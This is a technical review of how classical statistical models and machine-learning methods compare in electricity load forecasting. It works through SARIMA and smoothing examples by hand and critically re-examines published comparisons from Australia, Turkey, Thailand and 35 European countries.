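# Classical statistical models and machine learning in electricity load forecasting: the evidence and how to compare them fairly

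## Electricity demand, the forecasting task and the two families of methods

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much electricity the users of a grid, a region or a single building will draw at some future time. Engineers measure this demand, called load, in megawatts at a given moment and in megawatt-hours over a period such as a day or a month. Grid operators cannot store electricity cheaply in bulk, so generation has to match load continuously. Decisions about which power stations to run, when to repair them and how much fuel to buy come before anyone knows the load.

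For decades forecasters have relied on statistical time-series models, which describe a series with a short equation in its own past values. Many have since turned to machine learning, in which a flexible algorithm learns the relation between inputs and load from many examples. Opinions differ on how much this improves forecasts. Maneshni (2025) writes in *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids*, a master's thesis, that machine learning has been proven far more accurate. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) are more guarded in *Forecasting*, an encyclopaedia of the field with eighty authors. They still value the older methods, some of which are robust and less prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the past that will not recur. Maneshni's experiments, like most of the research, concern short-term forecasts. The question is more open for forecasts of weeks to a year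 ahead, which are also a different task.

### Who forecasts what, and how far ahead

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the moment it predicts. In Maneshni's classification, forecasts minutes to hours ahead are used to run the grid in real time. Forecasts up to about a week ahead are used for unit commitment (deciding which power stations to switch on) and economic dispatch (dividing the output among them at the lowest cost). Utilities need forecasts several weeks to a year ahead to buy fuel, schedule maintenance, trade energy and estimate revenue. Forecasts one to twenty years ahead inform decisions about new power stations and policy.

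Operators use the labels for these classes differently. *Board Education* (Woodfin and Billo, 2024) lists forecasts at ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, for the next two hours, the next seven days ("midterm") and the next ten years (long-term), with none between the last two. In Australia, the market operator's medium-term assessment looks 24 to 36 months ahead and helps companies decide when to take plant and lines out of service (AEMO, *Medium Term PASA Process Description*). A workable compromise is to use "medium-term" for horizons from a week or a few weeks to a year, but the number of days or months is more informative than the label.

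European law requires some of these forecasts. Under the article *Information on total load* in the British version of EU Regulation 543/2013, transmission operators must publish a day-ahead forecast for each market period, a week-ahead forecast of each day's maximum and minimum load, and month-ahead and year-ahead forecasts of each week's maximum and minimum. The year-ahead forecast is due by 15 December, so it extends more than twelve months ahead. According to *Total load forecast*, the Austrian operator APG uses past load and the type of day, including public holidays, at every horizon, but adds a temperature forecast only for the day-ahead forecast.

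That difference in inputs most clearly separates medium-term from day-ahead forecasting. Weather drives heating and cooling, but weather forecasts lose most of their skill within about two weeks. A forecaster working months ahead therefore has to assume average weather or run the model with the weather of many past years. ERCOT takes the second approach in its long-term work, and its *Load Forecast* page offers scenarios for 2026 under the weather of each year from 1980 to 2024.

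Hourly load data also contain much less information about yearly patterns than the number of values suggests. Five years of data contain about 43,800 values and some 1,800 daily cycles, which is plenty for forecasting tomorrow's load, but only five yearly cycles. A model forecasting next January has five past Januaries to learn from, and one of them may have been exceptionally mild.

Load also has a long-term trend. The stock of buildings, factories and appliances hardly changes from one day to the next, but over a year a recession, rooftop solar panels or a few data centres can shift the level of load. ERCOT publishes separate long-term figures for the large new loads that transmission companies expect. Some of these loads have no history for a model to extrapolate.

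### SARIMA, with one forecast by hand

The standard classical model for seasonal series is SARIMA, short for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average. It combines recent values with values from the same point in earlier seasons. Penn State's *Seasonal Models*, a set of course notes, gives the example of monthly sales of cooling fans, where both the last month or two and the same month a year ago help to predict this month. In full the model is

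φ(B) Φ(Bᵐ) (1 − B)ᵈ (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ yₜ = θ(B) Θ(Bᵐ) εₜ

where

- yₜ is the load in period t, and εₜ is a random error with mean zero, constant variance and no correlation over time;
- B is the backshift operator, which moves a series back one period, so that B yₜ = yₜ₋₁ and Bᵐ yₜ = yₜ₋ₘ;
- m is the number of periods in a season, for example 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle;
- (1 − B)ᵈ means "take the change from the previous period, d times", and (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ means "take the change from the same period of the previous season, D times";
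- φ(B) = 1 − φ₁B − φ₂B² − …, with p coefficients, brings in recent values, and Φ(Bᵐ) does the same with P coefficients at lags m, 2m and so on;
- θ(B) = 1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² + …, with q coefficients, brings in recent errors, and Θ(Bᵐ) does the same with Q coefficients at the seasonal lags.

Analysts abbreviate this to (p, d, q) × (P, D, Q)ₘ. They choose the orders by inspecting correlations in the data or by using an information criterion, a score that combines fit with a penalty for extra coefficients. They usually estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood.

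Differencing removes seasonality and trend from the series before the rest of the model is fitted. Lecture notes from Florida State University illustrate this with a series that repeats 4, 3, 2, 1 forever. Subtracting the value from one season earlier leaves zero everywhere. If the series also rises by a fixed amount c per period, the subtraction leaves c times the number of periods in a season. A monthly load with a yearly pattern that grows by 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) each month therefore becomes a constant 60 GWh. An ordinary difference, which subtracts the previous month's value, then removes the 60.

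A forecast by hand makes the equation less forbidding. Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, uses the monthly model (0, 1, 1) × (0, 1, 1)₁₂, which has one ordinary difference, one seasonal difference and two coefficients. (Gu writes the error terms with minus signs, which only flips the signs of the coefficients.) Multiplied out, it reads

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁ + Θεₜ₋₁₂ + θΘεₜ₋₁₃

Suppose it is the end of December 2025, the estimates are θ = −0.4 and Θ = −0.6, and the records show the following invented figures. The error is the actual load minus the forecast the model made one month earlier.

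| Month | Load (GWh) | Error (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5,000 | −25 |
| January 2025 | 5,300 | +50 |
| February 2025 | 4,800 | −20 |
| December 2025 | 5,100 | +80 |

For January 2026 the three load terms give 5,100 + 5,300 − 5,000 = 5,400, which is the January 2025 load plus the growth of 100 from December 2024 to December 2025. The error terms then adjust this figure. December 2025 was 80 above its forecast, and −0.4 × 80 = −32 removes part of that excess because it was probably temporary. January 2025 was 50 above its forecast, and −0.6 × 50 = −30 removes most of that excess. The last term adds 0.24 × (−25) = −6. The new error is unknown and is set to zero, so the forecast is 5,332 GWh.

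The February forecast is calculated the same way, with the January forecast in place of January's load and zero in place of January's error: 5,332 + 4,800 − 5,300 + (−0.6 × −20) + (0.24 × 50) = 4,856 GWh. Any error in the January forecast therefore carries over partly into the February forecast. With these coefficients, and ignoring uncertainty about their values, the typical error twelve months ahead is about 2.2 times the typical error one month ahead.

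### Regressors, smoothing and additive curves

Plain SARIMA has no place for a cold spell or a moved holiday. SARIMA with regressors adds one. The analyst writes load as a regression on outside variables, or covariates,

yₜ = β₀ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + βₖxₖₜ + ηₜ

and lets the remainder ηₜ follow a SARIMA process in place of pure noise, a seasonal version of the form in the University of New Mexico's *Dynamic regression models*. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Dynamic regression*, use that title's name for regressions with ARIMA remainders; in load studies the usual label is SARIMAX. Each β is the effect of one variable with the others fixed. Since both cold and heat raise load, analysts often enter temperature twice, as degrees below one threshold and degrees above another. A forecast then needs future values of every x. The calendar supplies the holidays, but nobody supplies next February's temperature.

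Exponential smoothing starts from a simpler rule. The new forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast:

ŷₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ŷₜ

The hat marks a forecast, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the weights shrink with age, from 0.6 for the latest value to 0.24 for the one before it and 0.096 for the next. Holt's method adds a trend, and the Holt–Winters method adds both a trend and seasonal terms. Statisticians later gave the whole family, labelled ETS for error, trend and seasonality, a probability model that let forecasters choose among the variants automatically and attach ranges to their forecasts. The family overlaps with ARIMA, the version of SARIMA without seasonal terms. As Petropoulos and colleagues note, the simple rule above is equivalent to an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model with θ = α − 1. The −0.4 in the hand calculation therefore corresponds to α = 0.6,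 which means that 60% of December's surprise carried over into the next forecast.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives up straight lines. It takes load to be a sum of smooth curves, for instance

load = β₀ + s₁(temperature) + s₂(day of the year) + s₃(date) + error

The analyst chooses the inputs, and the fitting procedure finds the shape of each curve, with a penalty on sharp bends so that the curves do not fit noise. The temperature curve can come out U-shaped without anyone setting thresholds, and the analyst can plot it to check that it makes sense.

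### How machine learning treats a series

A machine-learning forecaster first cuts the series into training pairs, each made of some inputs and the value to predict, called the target. If it has 60 months of load and predicts one month ahead from the previous twelve, the first pair matches months 1 to 12 with month 13, the second matches months 2 to 13 with month 14, and so on for 48 pairs. Each pair can also include covariates. An algorithm then searches for a function that turns inputs into targets with small errors. For longer horizons, the forecaster can either feed each prediction back in as an input, as the hand calculation did with January, or train a separate function to forecast each horizon directly. The second method leaves fewer training pairs, only 37 from the same 60 months for a forecast twelve months ahead. Hourly data yield tens of thousands of pairs, but these overlap heavily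 and still come from the same five winters.

Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice for such tables of pairs. A regression tree sorts the pairs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the load a week earlier exceeded some level, and predicts the average target in each final group. Boosting adds up many small trees. The first gives a rough prediction, and each later tree fits the remaining errors, with only a fraction of its correction added to the total. XGBoost and LightGBM, both of which Maneshni tests, are well-known implementations. Trees can capture thresholds and interactions that the forecaster hasn't specified, but their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training inputs, so the forecaster usually has to remove the trend first if load is growing.

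Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of the earlier steps forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, small functions that control how much of that summary to keep. In *Comparing peak electricity load forecasting models*, Wood, Matrone and colleagues (2026) train an LSTM to take a sequence of past hourly measurements and output a single number, a building's peak load the next day. They chose the length of the input and the number, type and size of the layers with a two-stage random search. The second stage trained the 100 best candidates from the first for longer.

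A global model uses one set of coefficients for many series, such as the loads of thirty countries or a thousand buildings, whereas a SARIMA analyst would fit each series separately. Pooling the series is one way to compensate for the shortage of yearly cycles. Five years of data from thirty countries give 150 country-years, but neighbouring countries share weather and recessions, so the gain is smaller than it would be with 150 independent years.

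Pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, extend the idea to series from different fields. A developer trains a large network once on data such as retail sales, traffic and energy use. A user then supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without training the network on that series, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The user can also train the network a little further on local data. The network learns any yearly cycles largely from the developer's training series.

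### What counts as classical

Researchers don't agree on which methods belong to which family. Nassif, Soudan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Statistical Techniques in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, sorted 240 journal papers and found that 43% used machine learning alone, 13% used other methods alone and 44% used hybrids. But they list ARIMA and "time series models" as stand-alone artificial-intelligence models, and support vector regression, which most textbooks treat as machine learning, as statistical. Moving these models to the other family would change the shares, so the 13% is a poor measure of how much classical work there is.

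Some models belong to both families. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), who came fifth of 105 teams in a 2012 forecasting competition, built a separate load model for each hour of the day. They used gradient boosting, a machine-learning technique, but added up smooth curves of single variables instead of trees, so the result is also an additive model, and the paper's keywords include both terms. Hybrids are also hard to classify, and one of Maneshni's models joins ARIMA to a support vector machine. ERCOT's *2025 Long Term Load Forecast Report* (2025) uses linear regression, which statistics and machine-learning courses both teach, with weather, customer premises and the calendar as inputs.

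Classical methods, narrowly defined, are SARIMA, with or without regressors, and exponential smoothing. A wider definition includes every model whose form an analyst specifies in advance, which adds linear regression and most GAMs. The choice of definition can change which family wins a comparison. If a GAM beats both SARIMA and a neural network on the same data, classical methods win under the wide definition and lose under the narrow one. To interpret a claim that classical methods beat machine learning, readers therefore need to know which models were compared, with what inputs and at what horizon.

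### Data splits, baselines and error measures

To compare methods, researchers divide the data into three parts. They use the training data to estimate a method's coefficients and the validation data to choose its settings, such as the orders of a SARIMA model or the size of a network. They then measure the finished method's accuracy on the test data, which should play no part in the earlier steps. Wood and colleagues keep the last 10% of each series for testing and use a random fifth of the rest to validate their LSTM. They have three or four years of data per building, so their test periods last about four to five months. That can be enough for day-ahead forecasts, but a year-ahead test of the same length would cover less than half of the yearly cycle.

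The forecast origin is the date on which a forecast is made, which is the end of December 2025 in the worked example. In rolling-origin evaluation, the researcher repeatedly moves the origin forward and makes a new forecast using only earlier data. This gives many forecasts at each horizon instead of one.

The information available at the forecast origin matters as much as the date. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* defines ex ante forecasts as those that use only information available in advance. Ex post forecasts use later observations, typically the weather that actually occurred. ERCOT produces both for its seven-day forecast. It records the errors of the forecasts it issued, then reruns the model with actual weather to produce a "backcast". The backcast separates model error from weather-forecast error, but no operator could have had it in time, and it tends to make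 models that depend on weather look more accurate than they would be in practice.

Every method also needs a simple benchmark, usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point of the last season. The formula, from University of New Mexico slides, is ŷ(T + h) = y(T + h − m(k + 1)), where T is the origin, h the horizon, m the length of the season and k the number of complete seasons in the h − 1 periods before the target. For example, the forecast for January 2026 is the value from January 2025. This is also the smallest seasonal SARIMA model, (0, 0, 0) × (0, 1, 0)ₘ, and has no parameters to estimate. The right season can differ between buildings. Wood and colleagues repeat the previous day for a residential building but the same day of the previous week for an industrial one, because the correlations in the data are stronger at those lags.

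Three measures summarise the errors over n forecasts:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, in the units of the load. The root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units but gives large errors extra weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual load. MAPE is the most common measure in the papers that Nassif and colleagues reviewed, although it has flaws that can change how methods rank.

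Suppose the actual load in the worked example is 5,360 GWh in January and 4,900 GWh in February. The SARIMA forecasts are then off by 28 and 44 GWh, and the seasonal naive forecasts by 60 and 100 GWh.

| Method | MAE (GWh) | RMSE (GWh) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 36 | 36.9 | 0.71% |
| Seasonal naive | 80 | 82.5 | 1.58% |

All three measures favour SARIMA here, mainly because load grew and the seasonal naive forecast has no trend.

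## Single-region studies and the Australian weekly peak test

Most comparisons of forecasting methods use data from one country, one state or even one substation. *The Importance of Environmental Factors in Forecasting Australian Power Demand* (Eshragh, Ganim and colleagues, 2020) forecasts weekly peak demand in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia at horizons of up to a year. It reports that SARIMA with weather regressors beat a recurrent neural network in all three states, with an average percentage error of 3.4% against 6.1%. This is not strong support for classical models, because the two models apparently did not work from the same information.

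### One forecast of 2017

The researchers trained every model on weekly data from January 2011 to December 2016 and forecast all 52 weeks of 2017 at once. Each state therefore has only one forecast origin and one test year.

They built two classical models per state. Plain SARIMA used only past demand. They chose its orders with the Akaike criterion corrected for short series, and took a seasonal difference at 52 weeks in every state. The other model, which they call a hybrid, adds maximum temperature, minimum temperature and solar exposure (the solar energy that falls on a flat square metre of ground) to SARIMA as regressors, all from one weather station per state. Each variable could be left out, enter as a straight line or enter as a quadratic curve, and they used the same criterion to choose among the 27 combinations. The chosen models included all three variables in New South Wales and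 Victoria, but left out solar exposure in South Australia.

The machine-learning model was a recurrent network trained as a global model. The researchers tuned its settings with an automatic search, but they had only 18 state-years of data, from three neighbouring states over six years. If such a network takes one year of weekly data as input and forecasts the next year, each state yields about 210 overlapping training pairs.

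The table gives the mean absolute error in megawatts for 2017, with MAPE in brackets.

| State | SARIMA with observed weather | Plain SARIMA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 1,643 (2.48%) | 3,962 (5.98%) | 3,497 (5.07%) |
| Victoria | 1,372 (3.37%) | 2,225 (5.49%) | 2,194 (5.30%) |
| South Australia | 504 (4.38%) | 885 (7.48%) | 950 (7.81%) |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The version of April 2020 has slightly different SARIMA errors and the same rankings.

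### Who had the weather of 2017

The hybrid's forecast for 2017 is ex post because its inputs were the temperatures and sunshine that the stations recorded that year. Eshragh and colleagues acknowledge this openly. They used recorded weather to show how much weather matters, which is the paper's main subject, and comparing the hybrid with plain SARIMA does this well. Adding the weather cut the MAE by 58.5% in New South Wales, 38.3% in Victoria and 43.0% in South Australia.

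The comparison with the network is harder to interpret because the network probably had no weather input. The researchers describe its training and settings but don't mention any. If it had none, the hybrid differed from the network in both method and information, and the weather data could explain most of the gap between them. Adding observed weather to SARIMA reduced the error by more than that gap in New South Wales and Victoria, and by 85% of it in South Australia.

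Plain SARIMA is the fairer comparison because, like the network, it used only past demand. The network's MAE was 12% lower than plain SARIMA's in New South Wales, 1% lower in Victoria and 7% higher in South Australia. The ranking by MAPE is the same. Overall, the two performed about equally, with the network slightly ahead. The largest gap, 465 MW in New South Wales, is not large compared with the effect of modelling choices. Plain SARIMA's MAE there was 3,742 MW in the April 2020 version, so revising the same method changed its error by 220 MW, nearly half the gap.

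In South Australia, a very simple SARIMA model performed best. The April 2020 version gives it as (2, 0, 0) × (0, 1, 0)₅₂, with one seasonal difference and two coefficients for recent weeks. As the horizon grows, the influence of recent weeks fades and the forecast becomes the demand in the same week of 2016, plus any constant growth term. A tuned recurrent network therefore did slightly worse than a model very close to the seasonal naive forecast.

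### Would forecast weather have done as well?

Eshragh and colleagues accept that a practical version of the hybrid would need weather forecasts and would be less accurate. But they argue that temperature and sunshine are strongly seasonal, so the forecast values should "maintain the majority of their predictive power".

This argument is weaker than it looks for a model with a yearly season. Sydney is hotter in January than in July every year, and SARIMA already captures that by starting from last January's demand. The regressors mainly add how much hotter or cooler this January is than a normal one, which is unknown a year ahead. According to the fitted coefficients for New South Wales, raising the average daily maximum in a summer week from 27 to 30 °C, with everything else fixed, adds roughly 4,000 MW to the weekly figure, or about 6%, which is more than twice the hybrid's average error.

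The regressors could still help, for a different reason: the history contains anomalies too. If a week in January 2016 was unusually hot, a forecast that repeats last year's demand repeats the effect of the heat. A model with temperature data for 2016 can subtract that effect and forecast demand under normal weather. To see how much this is worth, write demand in week t as

yₜ = sₜ + wₜ + eₜ

where sₜ is normal demand for that week of the year, wₜ is the effect of unusual weather and eₜ is everything else. If normal demand has not changed, repeating last year's value gives the error

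yₜ − yₜ₋₅₂ = (wₜ − wₜ₋₅₂) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₅₂)

If the weather effects of different years are independent and have variance W, weather contributes 2W to the variance of the error. Correcting the history for last year's weather removes wₜ₋₅₂ and reduces this contribution to W. Removing the rest requires the observed weather of the target year.

In South Australia the hybrid's MAE was 57% of plain SARIMA's, so its squared error was about 32% of SARIMA's, and weather accounts for the other 68%. Removing half of the weather part leaves 66% of SARIMA's squared error, which corresponds to 81% of its MAE, or about 720 MW. The same calculation gives about 3,030 MW in New South Wales and 1,850 MW in Victoria.

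The figures for New South Wales and Victoria are optimistic. The seasonal coefficients in those states' SARIMA models draw on more than one past year, so the forecasts carry over less of any single year's weather and leave less to correct. If the correction gained nothing, the hybrid's errors would equal plain SARIMA's, at 3,962 and 2,225 MW. The network's errors of 3,497 and 2,194 MW lie between the optimistic figures and plain SARIMA's, so either the hybrid or the network could have won in those two states. In South Australia, the network's error of 950 MW is above the hybrid's whole range, so the hybrid would probably still have won. The hybrid's advantage over plain SARIMA would have been at most 17 to 23%, well short of the published 38 to 59%.

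A forecaster who tried this would also have to be careful with the quadratic curves. Hot and cold weeks both raise demand, so entering average temperatures makes the forecast of average demand too low. Averaging the demand forecasts across weather scenarios like ERCOT's avoids the problem.

### Summed peaks and a station in Brisbane

The researchers calculated the "weekly peak" in this study by aggregating the highest demand of each of the seven days. The size of the errors suggests that they added the seven values up rather than taking the highest. An error of 1,643 MW is 2.48% of about 66,000 MW, which is far more than New South Wales could draw, but a seventh of that, about 9,500 MW, is a plausible daily peak for the state. The temperatures look like weekly sums as well. The fitted curve for maximum temperature in New South Wales has its lowest point at about 161, which is impossible in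 degrees Celsius but equals seven days at 23 °C.

Adding up seven days makes the target easier to forecast, because daily errors partly cancel. If the seven daily errors were independent and equally large, the percentage error of the sum would be 1/√7, or 38%, of a single day's. Hot spells last for days, so the real reduction is smaller. *Electrical peak demand forecasting* (2021), a review, lists a SARIMA study of daily peaks in New South Wales with MAPEs of 2.9 to 7.9% at horizons of one to seven days. The hybrid's 2.48% over a whole year is lower, but it is for a smoother quantity and relies on known weather.

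The sum of a week's daily peaks is also less useful for deciding how much generating capacity a state needs. Six days with peaks of 9,000 MW and one with a peak of 13,000 MW add up to the same total as seven days with peaks of about 9,570 MW, but the week with the extreme day needs about 3,400 MW more capacity.

It is also unclear whether the South Australian weather data came from the right city, and this doubt extends to the 720 MW estimate above. The paper names Adelaide as the relevant population centre, but its list of weather stations gives "Brisbane Weather Station", number 040913, for the state. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Brisbane, Queensland September 2026 Daily Weather Observations* (2026) confirms that this station is in Brisbane, about 1,600 kilometres from Adelaide. The mistake may be only in the list, since an earlier draft covered five states and the row could be left over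 from it. If the data did come from Brisbane, a 43% gain from weather would be hard to explain, because a hot week in Brisbane is often not a hot week in Adelaide. But a wrong station would help to explain why solar exposure added so little in this state, which surprised the researchers.

### Other regions, other winners

A weekly study of Turkey compared the methods on more equal terms, and a different method performed best. In *Forecasting Turkish electricity consumption*, Çağlayan-Akay and Topal (2024) used national consumption from June 2013 to the start of March 2020, kept the last 70 weeks for testing and gave no model any weather data. They compared SARIMA, two kinds of neural network and six hybrids of SARIMA and a network. Unlike the Australian model, these hybrids combine classical and machine learning methods. The main network takes the six latest weeks as inputs, which implies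 forecasts one week ahead, a much shorter horizon than in the Australian study.

One of the hybrids had the lowest RMSE, 0.0792 on log-transformed data. The main network on its own narrowly beat SARIMA, with 0.0799 against 0.0823, while the other network did much worse, at 0.1038. Çağlayan-Akay and Topal also ran Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether two methods' errors differ by more than chance would readily produce. The two-sided p-values against SARIMA were 0.08 for the best hybrid and 0.10 for the main network, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Using one-sided tests with the same test statistics, they obtained 0.04 and 0.05 and concluded that both models were more accurate than SARIMA.

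Even this narrow lead is doubtful, because they chose how many times to repeat the networks' training by comparing the candidates on the test period itself. Their table of results is labelled RMSE but evidently holds squared errors for these two models, since the square root of the lowest value in each column matches the final RMSE. Taking square roots throughout gives the following figures.

| Training repetitions | Main network | Winning hybrid | SARIMA |
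|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0821 | 0.0906 | 0.0823 |
| 10 | 0.0834 | 0.0809 | 0.0823 |
| 15 | 0.0820 | 0.0801 | 0.0823 |
| 20 | 0.0799 | 0.0852 | 0.0823 |
| 25 | 0.0815 | 0.0792 | 0.0823 |

With 10 repetitions, the network would have lost to SARIMA, and with 5 or 20, the winning hybrid would have lost too. A forecaster could not have known in advance which number to choose.

*Forecasting Electricity Demand in Thailand with an Artificial Neural Network Approach* (Kandananond, 2011) is often cited as an example of classical models and neural networks performing equally well. Eshragh and colleagues cite it for the finding that a neural network, regression and SARIMA did not differ significantly. But Kandananond used 25 annual totals, from 1986 to 2010. Annual data have no seasonal pattern, so the classical model was a non-seasonal ARIMA (0, 2, 2), not SARIMA. Kandananond also describes no held-out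 years, so the errors apparently measure how well each model fits the data used to build it. The MAPEs were 1.0% for the network, 2.8% for ARIMA and 3.3% for regression.

The network's close fit is unsurprising because it has 37 adjustable weights for 25 observations, with four inputs (population, GDP, a stock index and exports), six hidden units and one output. Kandananond trained 200 networks and kept the best five. The other four of those five had MAPEs of 2.6 to 3.3%, about the same as the classical models. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence. The p-values run from 0.78 to 0.93, which is odd when one method's average error is about a third of another's. They would make sense if the tests compared signed errors, which average near zero for any unbiased model, but then the tests would not measure accuracy.

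In other studies, the choice of models to compare largely determines which one does best. *Comparative Analysis of Time Series Forecasting Models for Hourly Energy Demand*, another study of Turkey, ranked an LSTM first, but the four classical models it tested were autoregressive and moving-average models up to ARIMA, none with seasonal terms. Hourly demand has strong daily and weekly cycles, so this result is little evidence of how an LSTM compares with SARIMA. *Türkiye İzmir-Manisa bölgesinde elektrik talebinin iki gün sonraki tahmini*, a study of the İzmir and Manisa regions, compared ARIMA with an LSTM for forecasting daily totals two days ahead, using data from 2020 to 2022. After the researchers adjusted the data with seasonal indicators, ARIMA became a serious competitor to the LSTM and needed much less computation.

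Results for machine-learning models vary just as much. In *Comparative Analysis for Electricity Load Forecasting using Machine Learning Models*, Adhikari (2026) gave six models the same inputs from Finland's hourly load, the calendar and the weather. A random forest, which averages many regression trees grown on random samples of the data, was the most accurate over short, medium and long test windows. The LSTM did worse than linear regression, but Adhikari took the models' settings from the literature without tuning them, and tuning might have improved the LSTM's accuracy. The study included no ARIMA or exponential smoothing model. Its data come only from 2025 and 2026, too short a span to train on a full year and then test a year ahead.

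Suyono, Syakur and Bakhtiar (2025), in *The Limits of Forecasting*, come closer to the Australian horizon by forecasting the weekly load of transformers at a substation on Java for the 52 weeks of 2024. They compared exponential smoothing with a yearly season against six trend curves with no season, from a straight line to a fourth-order polynomial. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods week by week, found no significant difference, and they recommend simple models over complex ones. They tested no machine learning, so the recommendation cannot extend to it. The test statistic is also puzzling. It averages 6 when seven methods are equally good, but they report 0.25, which would mean an extraordinarily close tie.

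Sometimes the reported errors cannot be used to rank the models. *Data-driven Insights for Informed Decision-Making* (2025), a study of Libya, reports an RMSE of 0.13 for an LSTM, 273 for XGBoost and 552 for SARIMA. The MAE and MAPE of the other two models imply an average load of about 1,600 in the same units, so the LSTM's RMSE would be less than 0.01% of the average load. It is far more likely that the researchers calculated the LSTM's errors on rescaled data and never converted them back.

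A single-region study can refute a general claim. The South Australian figures, if the data are correct, show that a tuned network does not always beat a forecast that repeats last year's demand. A study can also measure the effect of one change when the researchers hold everything else fixed, as the Australian team did by adding weather to SARIMA. Ranking two families of methods is much harder, because the region, year, horizon, inputs and effort spent on each model all change from one study to the next.

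Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that their own proposal wins. Çağlayan-Akay and Topal list 31 earlier studies of electricity consumption, and plain ARIMA, SARIMA or exponential smoothing comes first in none of them. They compiled the list to review hybrid models, so it is not a fair sample of the literature. Still, a count of wins across such papers would partly reflect which methods researchers wanted to promote, including the Australian hybrid.

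## Tests across many European countries

A comparison across many countries is less likely to depend on one region's climate or economy. Dudek and Pełka (2020), in *Pattern Similarity-Based Machine Learning Methods for Mid-Term Load Forecasting*, forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries up to twelve months ahead. Exponential smoothing had a lower average percentage error than SARIMA, both did better than an LSTM, and a combination of smoothing and machine learning did better than all three. But all these forecasts were for 2014, so the study tests the methods on only one year.

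The data come from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Eleven countries have 24 years of data, six have 17, four have 12, two have 8 and twelve have 5, all ending in 2014. The researchers forecast the whole of 2014 from earlier data, so the twelve shortest series had four years of training data. They gave none of the methods weather or economic data, which avoided the main problem with the Australian comparison. Their classical model, which they call ARIMA, has seasonal terms, so other authors would call it SARIMA.

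### Forecasting from the shape of past years

Dudek and Pełka's own methods find past periods in which demand had a similar shape to the latest one, and assume that demand will now change as it did after those periods.

1. Take the latest n months of demand, for example 12. Subtract their mean and divide by their spread, D = √Σ(Eₜ − Ē)², where Eₜ is demand in month t and Ē is the mean. The result is a pattern x that keeps only the shape.
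2. Do the same for every earlier run of n months, and pair each with a pattern y for the twelve months that followed it.
3. Measure the distance between the latest pattern and each earlier x, and give closer ones more weight.
4. Average the y patterns with those weights.
5. Multiply the average by a spread and add a level, to turn the shape back into an amount of electricity.

The most accurate version uses kernel regression, which sets the weights in step 3 with a bell-shaped curve:

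wᵢ = exp(−½ Σₜ (xₜ − xᵢₜ)² / hₜ²) / Σⱼ exp(−½ Σₜ (xₜ − xⱼₜ)² / hₜ²)

Here xᵢ is the i-th earlier pattern and h is the bandwidth. When h is small, the forecast relies on the few closest matches, and as h grows, it approaches a plain average of all past years. Dudek and Pełka also tested a nearest-neighbour method, a "fuzzy neighbourhood" method and a "general regression neural network". These differ from kernel regression only in the weighting formula, and the formulas printed for the last two are identical. The similar errors of the four methods are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

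Step 5 requires the level and spread of the forecast year, which aren't known yet. The basic version uses the past year's values and relies on the y patterns to account for the usual growth. This goes wrong when a trend reverses. If a country's demand fell for years and then recovers, the basic version forecasts further decline. The hybrid version uses ETS or ARIMA to forecast next year's level and spread from their past annual values. Suppose the averaged pattern has the value 0.35 for January, and ETS forecasts a monthly mean of 5,000 GWh and a spread of 1,500 GWh. The January forecast is then 5,000 + 0.35 × 1,500 = 5,525 GWh.

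The ETS part is often just simple exponential smoothing of the past annual means. *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues, 2020) lists the chosen settings, and in 21 of the 35 countries the model for the level has no trend.

### Results for 2014

The table gives average errors over the 35 countries. The multilayer perceptron, a neural network with one hidden layer, also worked on patterns. RMSE is in gigawatt-hours.

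| Method | Median error | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.73% | 6.11% | 432 |
| ARIMA | 3.32% | 5.65% | 463 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.97% | 5.27% | 379 |
| ETS | 3.50% | 5.05% | 375 |
| Kernel regression, basic | 2.84% | 5.00% | 352 |
| Kernel regression with ARIMA | 2.85% | 4.59% | 340 |
| Kernel regression with ETS | 2.68% | 4.37% | 321 |

Basic kernel regression and ETS have nearly equal MAPEs, at 5.00% and 5.05%. Combining them lowers the MAPE to 4.37%, a much larger gain than choosing one over the other. The perceptron's MAPE also falls, from 5.27% to 4.80%, when ETS supplies the level and spread. These results support using a classical method to forecast how much electricity a country will use over the year and a machine-learning method to forecast how the months will differ, more strongly than they support using either family alone.

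### ARIMA, ETS and Montenegro

ARIMA had a lower median error than ETS (3.32% against 3.50%) but a higher MAPE (5.65% against 5.05%). It was slightly more accurate in a typical month but much less accurate in its worst months, and the size of those worst errors affects the MAPE, which is a mean, but not the median.

Montenegro is the extreme case in Dudek and Pełka's results, with errors above 25%, and they note that no model forecast the series well. An error that large adds at least 0.7 percentage points to an average over 35 countries, which is more than the difference between ARIMA and ETS. The errors were so large because recorded demand in March and April 2013 was about twice its usual value, which may reflect a real event or a fault in the data.

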